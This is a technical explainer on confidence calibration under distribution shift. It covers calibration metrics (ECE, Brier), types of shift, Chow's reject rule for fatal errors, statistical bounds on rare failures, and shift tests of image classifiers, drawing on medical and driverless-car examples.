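# Calibration under distribution shift: image classifiers, anomaly detectors and language models where errors are fatal

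## What calibration is and how a change of inputs breaks it

A system's confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is correct, whatever method produces the number. The system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it is calibrated when rain falls on about 70% of them. The same test applies to software that classifies X-rays, monitors a machine for faults or answers questions in text. Calibration matters most when somebody will act on the answer and the action can kill a person or cannot be undone.

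People check calibration on one set of data and then use the system on another. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. If a hospital buys a new scanner, or a disease becomes rarer, answers given with 90% confidence might be right only 70% of the time, even if that confidence was accurate last year. The output may not show that anything has changed.

For a classifier, a system that picks one answer from a fixed list, Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the usual formal definition. For every confidence level c,

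P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c

If a model is calibrated, about seven in ten of the answers it gives with 0.7 confidence should be right. Ten cases are too few to test this reliably. For a precise calibration curve of a medical risk model, *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients who have the condition and 200 who do not.

### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

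Discrimination is how well a score ranks one group of cases above another, such as ill patients above healthy ones or correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

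Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a disease, and an invented system A produces these predictions:

| True state | Patients | Probability of disease from system A |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 10 | 60% |
| Healthy | 90 | 55% |

Every ill patient gets a higher score than every healthy one, so the AUROC is 1.0, and a doctor who treats everyone above 58% makes no mistakes. But the scores are badly calibrated as probabilities, because none of the patients at 55% is ill and all of those at 60% are.

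System B gives everybody the base rate:

| True state | Patients | Probability of disease from system B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 10 | 10% |
| Healthy | 90 | 10% |

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk of illness, and 10 of them are ill. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives ill and healthy patients the same score, so its predictions don't help a doctor decide whom to treat.

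Real systems get close to A. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested a publicly released heart model on 45,878 patients at a hospital not involved in its training. For aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, the AUROC was a respectable 0.78. The average predicted risk was 40%, but only 5% of the patients had the condition. The same overestimate appeared on the model's own benchmark data, so the change of hospital did not cause it.

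AUROC cannot reveal this sort of fault, because it uses only the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every risk from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. The 2019 paper on calibration compares two British models of cardiovascular risk, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the customary 20% threshold, the first model, which was calibrated, selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment. The second overestimated risk and selected 206.

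### Where the confidence comes from

An image classifier produces one number per class, say 0.93 for "benign" and 0.07 for "malignant". The network's final step, a function called softmax, makes the numbers positive and makes them sum to one. They then have the form of probabilities, but softmax does not ensure that they match observed frequencies. The largest number serves as the classifier's confidence.

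An anomaly detector learns what normal cases look like and scores each new case by how far it departs from them, for example by its distance from the nearest normal examples. A score of 3.7 is not a probability. We can measure how well the scores separate normal cases from anomalies, but calibration has no meaning until someone converts them to probabilities. In practice an engineer picks a threshold, perhaps the value that only 1% of normal cases exceed. That 1% is the false-alarm rate, and like a confidence it is a frequency measured on old data that may not hold on new data.

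A language model's confidence could be measured in several ways. The model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word), so one can read off the probability of the token that gives the answer. One can also ask the model to state a percentage, or put the same question to it many times and count how often the answers agree. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared token probabilities with stated percentages in three models and found that the token probabilities tended to be higher. They also noted that if a model reasons in writing and has already written that the answer should be C, the probability of the token "C" on the next line mostly measures whether the model copies its own conclusion.

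### Two measures of error

The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Pavlovic works an example with nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads and five bins of width 0.2. Two bins stay empty, which leaves three to calculate:

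| Bin | Confidences | Right | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.58, 0.51 | 1 of 2 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.78, 0.64, 0.70, 0.63 | 3 of 4 | 0.750 | 0.6875 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.92, 0.85, 0.83 | 2 of 3 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 |

ECE = (2/9 × 0.045) + (4/9 × 0.0625) + (3/9 × 0.200) ≈ 0.104

A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0. Here, confidence was too low in the middle bin and too high in the top one. The ECE ignores the direction of these errors, although for a dangerous action only the overconfidence in the top bin is likely to hurt anyone.

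The Brier score needs no bins. For a yes-or-no outcome it is the average squared distance between the predicted probability pᵢ and what happened, with yᵢ equal to 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

With more than two classes, one also sums the squares over the classes. Lower is better, and on average no wrong set of probabilities can beat the correct one. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a perfect ranker can score worse than a useless system, as systems A (0.29) and B (0.09) above do. It also depends on how common the event is. Predicting the base rate for everyone scores 0.25 when half the patients are ill and 0.0099 when 1% are, so a Brier score means little without that baseline. The heart model did worse than the baseline on all eleven of its individual diagnoses.

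### What ECE hides

One weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If ECE uses the probability of disease, system A scores 0.455 with ten equal bins and 0.535 with twenty, because 55% and 60% share a bin only when there are ten. Language models are prone to this because they report a handful of round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between ten bins and twenty. The choice of bins is probably not the worst problem, though. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models by patient group, found an average ECE of 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with bins holding equal numbers of patients, and the two methods ranked the groups in nearly the same order.

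Errors can also cancel inside a bin. *Beyond ECE* (2026) shows why by rewriting the formula, which sums the signed errors in each bin before taking the absolute value. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024), half the cases in a bin have a score of 0.35, the other half have a score of 0.65, and the true frequency is 0.5 for both halves. The ECE is 0, although every score is off by 0.15. A lower ECE after a change to the system may therefore reflect either better confidences or more cancellation.

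Finer bins would fix that case, but they don't help when the same score is too low for one group and too high for another. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to a set of scans, half from a new machine and half from an old one, and is right on 95% of the new machine's scans and 65% of the old machine's. It is right 80% of the time overall, so the ECE is zero. But a patient scanned on the old machine faces a 35% chance of error, not the 20% that the score implies. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls this remaining error the grouping loss.

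Because ECE is an average, it can also hide rare but disastrous errors. A system that gives every answer 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores can't show which 1% of answers will be wrong. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that ECE can look misleadingly low in this way on any task with high accuracy. *KAISEN* examined the worst bin as well as the average, and treated deaths in hospital as the decision where the worst bin matters most. It concluded that an audit using ECE alone understates the worst miscalibration and sometimes identifies the wrong way of dividing patients as the problem.

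### Why ECE figures from different tests do not rank

Which system has the lowest ECE can depend on the questions, so comparing published ECE figures is not a reliable way to choose one. Michael and colleagues tested eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On true-or-false trivia, OpenAI's o3 had an ECE of 0.04 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.15. On science questions the order flipped, with o3 at 0.15 and Gemini at 0.03.

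o3's ECE differed between the two sets because its accuracy changed while its average confidence stayed at about 83%. Its accuracy was 86% on the trivia and 98% on the science, so its confidence was about 3 points too low on the trivia and about 15 points too low on the science. An ECE therefore depends on the difficulty of the questions as much as on the model.

ECE also depends on how confidence is defined. In a two-class problem, some researchers compute it on the probability of the chosen class, which can never fall below 0.5, and others on the probability of the "positive" class, such as disease. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains how this choice changes which bins the predictions fall into. For a rare disease, the second definition makes almost any model look well calibrated. If a model gives everyone a risk of 0.1% and the true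 rate is 1%, its ECE is only 0.009, even though its estimate is too low by a factor of ten. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that ECE falls as the test set grows, even when the model's calibration stays the same.

Measured calibration also depends on what counts as the right answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used images and sentence pairs that dozens of people had labelled, often with disagreement. Temperature scaling, a simple method of recalibration, gave a worse Brier score against the full spread of human answers when fitted to single labels than when fitted to the spread itself. This held for all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the gap was much larger for text than for images.

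ECE is still useful for comparing like with like: the same test cases, the same definition of confidence and the same bins.

### How inputs change

The joint probability of an input X and its right answer Y equals both P(X) × P(Y|X) and P(Y) × P(X|Y). The main kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y|X), the relation between input and answer, stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists new scanners, new imaging protocols and different patient populations as typical causes. In theory, the shift should not harm a model that has learned the right relation, though *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds the condition that the training data must cover the new cases. If the model is imperfect, a new mix can also break its calibration, because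 errors that used to cancel out no longer do. In the two-scanner example, if the old machine's share of patients rises from half to 90%, accuracy at 80% confidence drops to 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 65% = 68%. The model and its accuracy on each machine stay the same.

**Label shift** is a change in P(Y), how common each class is, while each class looks the same as before. In medicine people usually call it prevalence shift. Bayes' rule gives its effect exactly. Suppose a score means a 50% chance of disease in a clinic where 10% of patients are ill. Before the scan the odds of disease were 1 to 9, and after it they are 1 to 1, so the evidence in the image multiplied the odds by 9. Now take the system to a clinic where 1% are ill. The evidence is worth the same factor of 9, but the starting odds are 1 to 99:

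(1/99) × 9 = 1/11

Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of 1/12, so about 8% of patients with that score are ill. Moving the model from the low-risk clinic to the high-risk one is worse when a missed case is the danger, because a score that meant an 8% risk in the first clinic means a 50% risk in the second.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this on 30 medical imaging tasks. They developed the models with balanced classes, then made some classes up to ten times as common as others in the test data. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it would not have revealed this. Of 53 earlier papers that used the same data, only one mentioned recalibration.

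The **relation between input and answer**, P(Y|X), can also change. Castro and colleagues give the example of health centres that grade the same image on different scales, or that use trainees in one place and senior radiologists in another. They also consider diseases that show up differently in the anatomy of a new population. You cannot learn the new relation from unlabelled scans. Where the grading differs, somebody may have to relabel cases.

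An **out-of-distribution input** is of a kind absent from the training data. If a chest X-ray classifier has only the classes "healthy" and "bacterial pneumonia", both are wrong for a patient with a new virus. Any confidence above zero is then too high, but softmax still makes the two confidences sum to one. Terminology varies, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classifies a new pandemic disease as covariate shift. It is useful to distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from covariate shift because reweighting old cases cannot help when none of them resembles the new one.

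Real shifts tend to occur together. In the chest X-ray data used in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the scanner, the prevalence and the population all changed at once. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that a new scanner and a change in prevalence can move a model's outputs in similar ways, but a correction for one can fail on the other.

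### Exchangeability

Several methods for guaranteeing an error rate rely on the single assumption that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them into any order would not change their joint probability. Suppose we set aside 1,000 scans to check a system, and then a new scan comes in. If all 1,001 are exchangeable, the new scan is no more likely than any other to have the highest error score, or the tenth highest. We can use that fact to state how often errors will exceed a given size.

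Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independence. Scans drawn at random from a fixed archive without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what is left. It is still a strong assumption. Any of the shifts above breaks it, and so does slow drift, where patients differ a little more from the calibration set every month.

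## Working out how much confidence a fatal error demands

Suppose a system must either act on its answer or pass the case to somebody else. Acting on a wrong answer costs L, acting on a right one costs nothing, and deferring costs c whatever the truth turns out to be. If the answer is wrong with probability p, acting costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper than deferring only when

pL < c, which means p < c/L

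The system should act alone only when its confidence is above 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of asking a person and L is the harm of an error. If a radiologist's second look costs $100 and we put the harm of a missed cancer at $1 million, the system should clear a scan alone only when the chance of a missed cancer is below 1 in 10,000, which means a confidence above 99.99%. In a photo app, mislabeling a dog might do twice as much harm as asking the user, so 50% would be enough.

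This assumes that whoever takes over never makes the same mistake. If the fallback makes it with probability q, deferring costs c + qL, and the condition becomes

p < q + c/L

So if the radiologist would also miss 1 cancer in every 1,000 such scans, the system may act at error rates up to 1.1 in 1,000. That limit is eleven times the first answer, so the quality of the fallback matters a great deal.

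### Chow's rule

Chow published the classical form of this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Divide both costs by L, so that an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d = c/L. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule out for two classes, here "ill" and "healthy":

- If P(ill) is above 1 − d, answer "ill".
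- If P(ill) is below d, answer "healthy".
- Otherwise, reject the case.

With d = 0.2, a P(ill) of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96, because both are above 0.8. The probabilities only need to be on the correct side of a threshold.

In medicine, false negatives and false positives are rarely equally harmful, so each answer needs its own threshold. If missing a cancer is 10,000 times as bad as deferring to a doctor, and a needless biopsy is five times as bad, the system should clear patients whose probability of cancer is below 0.01%, order biopsies for those above 80%, and refer everyone in between to a doctor.

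A stricter threshold requires more rejections to prevent each additional error. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result that if you plot errors against rejections, the slope of the curve at any point equals the rejection threshold there. When the threshold is 10%, the next cases to reject are those with a 10% chance of error, so ten more rejections prevent one error. When it is 0.1%, preventing one more error takes 1,000 rejections. Chow's rule stops at the point where those rejections do as much harm as the error.

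These calculations require correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate.

### Why averages miss the tail

Whether a miscalibrated probability does harm depends on the decision threshold. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) measures calibration error by how much someone loses by trusting the predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time, for an ECE of 0.2. Someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% loses nothing, because every forecast is on the correct side of that threshold. But someone who cancels an outdoor job when the forecast is above 30% will cancel on all the days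 when the true chance is 20%.

When errors are fatal, the decision threshold is near one end of the probability scale. Suppose a system screens 10,000 patients and clears 9,900 of them at a stated risk of 0.1%. It misses about 10 cases if that risk is correct, but about 50 if the true risk is 0.5%. If its probabilities for the other 100 patients are correct, this error raises the ECE from 0 to 0.99 × 0.004, or about 0.4 percentage points. That is a smaller change than in the KAISEN audit of clinical models, where changing only the type of bins moved the average ECE by 0.7 points.

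The Brier score barely changes either. For the cleared patients, it is 0.004991 when the system outputs a probability of 0.1% and 0.004975 when it outputs the true 0.5%, a difference of about 0.3%.

The difference between the stated and true risk reverses the decision. If a missed case is 500 times as harmful as a deferral, patients should be deferred when their risk exceeds 0.2%. At the stated risk of 0.1%, clearing all 9,900 patients is right, with an expected harm equivalent to 4,950 deferrals. At the true risk of 0.5%, the expected harm is equivalent to 24,750 deferrals, so deferring all 9,900 would have been better.

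Forecasters of floods and storms have a similar problem, since they care most about outcomes that almost never happen. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail. (Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution.) They extend the result to sets of such rules. Their own test checks whether outcomes pass a high threshold as often as predicted, and whether they exceed it by as much as predicted.

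A forecast can pass one part and fail the other. In one of their examples, the forecaster predicts the right number of extreme events on average, but the extremes that occur go far beyond what the forecast for that occasion allowed. Their theory is about quantities such as rainfall. Only the first part has a direct counterpart for a classifier, which is to check whether about 1 in 1,000 of the cases with a stated risk of 0.1% are ill.

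Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, corrected forecasts at and above a threshold chosen in advance. Across eight datasets, this improved calibration at the threshold more than correcting the whole distribution did, but with some losses in overall calibration and scores. The system with the best average performance may therefore be the wrong choice for a decision that depends on the tail.

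### When nobody can undo the error

Most errors can be put right, which limits the loss they cause. If a bank's software blocks a genuine payment, the bank can apologise and release it, so L is little more than the cost of doing that. A death can't be put right, so L has no such limit when an error is fatal.

A person killed by an error also cannot learn from it. A patient who reacts badly to a drug and recovers can refuse it next time. If the patient dies, the hospital may learn from the death and change its threshold, but this only helps later patients. Expected cost is an average over many cases, so it suits a hospital that sees thousands of them better than it suits a patient with one life to lose.

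Irreversibility also makes waiting more valuable. Suppose that wrongly sending a patient home costs 10,000 and admitting the patient costs 100, so the threshold is 1%. The system puts the chance of a dangerous condition at 0.8%. Under the simple rule the patient goes home, at an expected cost of 80. But suppose a night of observation costs 20 and reveals for certain whether the condition is there. Waiting then costs 20 plus a 0.8% chance of an admission, or 20.8 in total, which beats both of the other options. Sending the patient home at once is now the best choice only if

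10,000p < 20 + 100p

so p must be below about 0.2%. The chance to learn more has made the threshold five times stricter. If the hospital could instead call the patient back before any harm was done, the night of observation would gain nothing.

Waiting can kill people too. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas, makes this argument on its safety data page against holding vehicles back until they are perfect. It cites modelling by RAND, a research institute, in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its argument applies the rule above to a case where the fallback is itself dangerous. The argument holds only if someone can show that p is below q.

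The calculation needs a finite L, though some people object to it because they think no value can be put on a life. If L is infinite, the threshold c/L is zero, so no system or doctor may ever act. If deferring can also kill, both options have infinite expected loss and the rule can't be used to choose between them.

The usual alternative is to cap the probability of a fatal error directly, then pick the cheapest option under the cap. This still implies a price of sorts. If we defer every case where the risk of a fatal error is above 1 in a million, and each deferral costs $100, we are willing to spend up to $100 million to prevent one death. Someone who raises the objection could answer that this number is a by-product of the cap, not anyone's valuation of a life. They could also say that expected cost adds costs that fall on different people, since the hospital pays c and the patient bears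 L.

This second point seems right, but it has less force when the fallback can also kill. Requiring p < q compares one risk of death with another, so it doesn't require putting a price on a death. That price enters only through c/L, the extra risk we accept to save the cost of deferring. A builder could therefore start from p < q and treat any risk above q as needing the consent of the people exposed to it.

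### How many clean cases show that an error is rare

Suppose a system has been right on every one of n independent test cases. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. We can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a system makes no errors in n test cases, its error rate is below about 3/n "at 95% confidence". The 95% refers to the test procedure, which would wrongly pass a system exactly at that limit 5% of the time. It is unrelated to the system's confidence in an answer.

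| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed at 95% | Clean cases needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

A single error among the cases raises the 29,956 to about 47,400.

Drug safety researchers use the same formula, called the "rule of three", for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. Poor detection weakens the bound, so if reviewers overlook half of a system's fatal errors, 30,000 apparently clean cases support a bound of only 1 in 5,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies within subgroups. If only 3,000 of the 30,000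 scans came from an old scanner, the bound for patients on that scanner is 1 in 1,000.

For the most demanding uses, these numbers become impractically large. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) took a typical target for aircraft control, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

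They also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing.

The other shortcut is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure, and the testers would conclude that the system was about a thousand times safer than it is. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a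 million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

Butler and Finelli's arithmetic gives shorter testing times for systems that receive inputs less often. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system gets one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the same target drops to 1.32 years. Many medical classifiers are closer to this case. Testers would still need about 400 million inputs with known right answers, though, and for scans they would probably run out of confirmed diagnoses long before they ran out of computing time.

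Self-driving cars are the best-known case. In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to match or beat this, assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour:

| What the test should show | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human rate, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
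| Death rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate 20% better than the human rate (with 80% power) | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first of these tests would take only 3.9 million miles for injuries, because they are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide the evidence needed about deaths.

One reply is that engineers have grounds for trusting a car before it drives a mile. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cautiously adds these prior beliefs to the calculation, which reduces the miles required from 275 million to 69 million. The benefit disappears if people die, and after 43 deaths the same method requires ten to twenty times as many miles as the alternatives. A researcher who had reworked the problem this way wrote in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle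 Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on how much confidence one could justify beforehand.

Ten years later, at the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first row. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same roads, about 3 instead of an expected 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

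The total also pools many versions of the software. Waymo defends this as normal in road safety research, and it is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole programme so far, but it is weaker evidence about the version now on the road. Koopman (2025) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update and every change in the environment potentially invalidates the earlier experience.

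### What a shift does to the bound

How much of the evidence survives a change of inputs? Under covariate shift there is an exact answer. Let e(x) be the chance that the system is wrong on input x, which stays the same, and let P(x) and Q(x) be how common that input is in testing and in use. Suppose no input is more than w times as common in use as in testing, so Q(x) ≤ w × P(x) for every x. Then

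error rate in use = Σ Q(x) e(x) ≤ w × Σ P(x) e(x) = w × error rate in testing

In the earlier two-scanner example, the old machine's share of patients rose from 50% to 90%, so w is 1.8. Multiplying the 20% error rate in testing by w gives a limit of 36%. The actual rate was 32%, and it would have reached the limit only if every error came from the old machine.

For rare errors, the factor w multiplies the number of error-free cases needed. If 30,000 error-free cases show that the error rate in testing is below 1 in 10,000, and w is 10, they show only that the rate in use is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate in use is below 1 in 10,000 takes 300,000 error-free cases. The bound also holds for label shift, where w is the largest factor by which any class has become more common.

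If there is no limit w, nothing follows from the test at all. Suppose 1% of patients have a new disease that was absent from testing. The system could be wrong about every one of them, and 30,000 clean cases would look exactly the same. More generally, if a share s of the inputs in use is of kinds that testing never included, and the rest stay within the factor w, the error rate is at most

w × error rate in testing + s

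Keeping the rate of fatal errors below 1 in 10,000 requires that fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs be of an unfamiliar kind, unless the system recognises them and defers.

Nobody can determine w from the test data, because the inputs that matter most hardly ever appear in it. Restricting where the system operates is one way to control w. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider Waymo's data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. This restriction makes it harder to predict how the cars would do elsewhere, but it helps keep w small where they do drive. Language models are at the other extreme, since people can ask them anything. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that their reliability depends on how each user uses them, so a w that holds for one user may be far too low for another.

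The bound fails if e(x) itself changes, either because the right answers change or because the developer updates the model. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) therefore restricts its results to periods between significant software updates or changes of environment.

The estimate of p should also include the chance that the test results no longer apply. Suppose 30,000 test cases without an error support an error rate of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the inputs have changed so much that the system is now wrong 10% of the time. That possibility alone adds 1 in 1,000 to the probability of error, which is ten times the rate supported by the test.

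## Testing an image classifier on changed inputs

Error-free test cases provide little evidence about how a classifier will perform on changed inputs unless somebody can limit how much the inputs change, and usually nobody can. The builder can instead run a shift test, which means freezing the whole system, including any recalibration and the confidence threshold for acting, and measuring how it performs on images that differ from the training data in a known way. Recalibration has to stay frozen because nobody will have labelled examples of the new images when they first arrive.

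### Where the changed images come from

**Synthetic corruptions** are the easiest changed inputs to produce. The tester takes images with known answers and blurs them, compresses them or adds noise, usually at five levels of severity. The standard example, ImageNet-C, uses photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. It applies 19 types of damage at five levels each, which gives 95 damaged copies of every photograph. Because the clean and damaged versions show the same image, any difference in the result comes from the damage.

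Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added clouds, sensor noise and motion blur to satellite and aerial images. They damaged the raw pixels before rescaling them with statistics from the training images, because a deployed system would rescale new images the same way. They added no clouds in their tests of segmentation (labelling every pixel), because the task in one dataset is to find clouds, and an added cloud would have changed the right answer. At the highest severity, clouds cover the whole image, and perhaps nobody could identify the land below. A wrong answer is excusable there, but the model should give it with low confidence.

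Corruptions can simulate a dirty lens, a worse sensor or bad weather, but not a new disease or doctors who grade scans differently. Severity grades are also not physical units. Lehmann and colleagues tuned the noise to each type of sensor, so a result such as "safe up to severity 3" can't be applied to another camera until someone measures how noisy its images are.

**Data from elsewhere** is more realistic. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-R has drawings, cartoons and sculptures of the same classes. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that people recognise. Its makers picked them because a ResNet-50, a common older network, got them wrong, so a low score for that network is guaranteed. EarthShift, a benchmark for satellite images, holds out whole regions, sensors and time periods.

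In medicine, the equivalent test uses images from a hospital or scanner that supplied no training data. Several things usually change at once, as in the chest X-rays of Roschewitz and colleagues, so a bad result doesn't identify the cause. A good result at one new hospital is also weak evidence that the classifier will do well at another.

The builder can test on **changed populations** using existing data. They can train without a group, such as patients over 80, and then test on that group, or resample the test set to make a disease rarer, as Godau and colleagues did. This works only for groups with enough labelled cases. For inputs that belong to none of the classes, the useful figure is the share that the system answers with confidence above its threshold.

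Recalibrating to a single label per image, instead of the full spread of human answers, left Dogah's image classifiers slightly too confident and worsened their Brier scores by only 0.002 to 0.003. The effect could be larger for medical scans, because radiologists probably disagree more about a faint shadow on a lung than people do about the photographs in this test, which showed things like frogs and lorries.

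### Results from 2017 to 2021

In an early study, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tested networks only on unchanged images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a simple network with a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%, because its confidence was far above its accuracy. ECE increased with network depth and width.

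Their explanation is that training rewards a network for the probability it gives to the right class. Even after the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can improve its training score by raising its confidence. In one run, the last part of training cut the error on test images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) still find this pattern in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. Their ResNet-50 had its lowest ECE after about 60 of 200 passes through the training data, and the remaining passes added little accuracy.

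Guo and colleagues' remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits (the scores a network computes for each class before softmax) by one number, T, chosen on held-out data. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing its answer. Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% on images from the same source as the training data.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether such remedies still work after a shift. They damaged the test images of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet in 16 ways, each at five intensities, and compared several methods. Two of these methods average many predictions. Dropout runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and an ensemble runs separately trained networks, here ten. The table gives the ECE across the 80 combinations of damage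 and intensity. A quarter of these combinations gave an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

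Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error on clean and lightly damaged images, but the error rose steeply as the damage grew. Good calibration on familiar data therefore did not reliably predict good calibration under shift. Ensembles degraded least, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Making a single network wider gave no benefit, so the gain did not come from size alone.

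Ensembles had only average ECE on data about advertisement clicks, where temperature scaling gave a worse median ECE than no recalibration (0.113 against 0.097). When Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on a dataset with no digits, the networks still made predictions with high confidence under most methods.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which compared 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and its shifted versions. The newest families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, were accurate and well calibrated, and their calibration worsened more slowly as images were damaged more heavily. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that older image networks rely on. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better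 calibrated on badly damaged ones.

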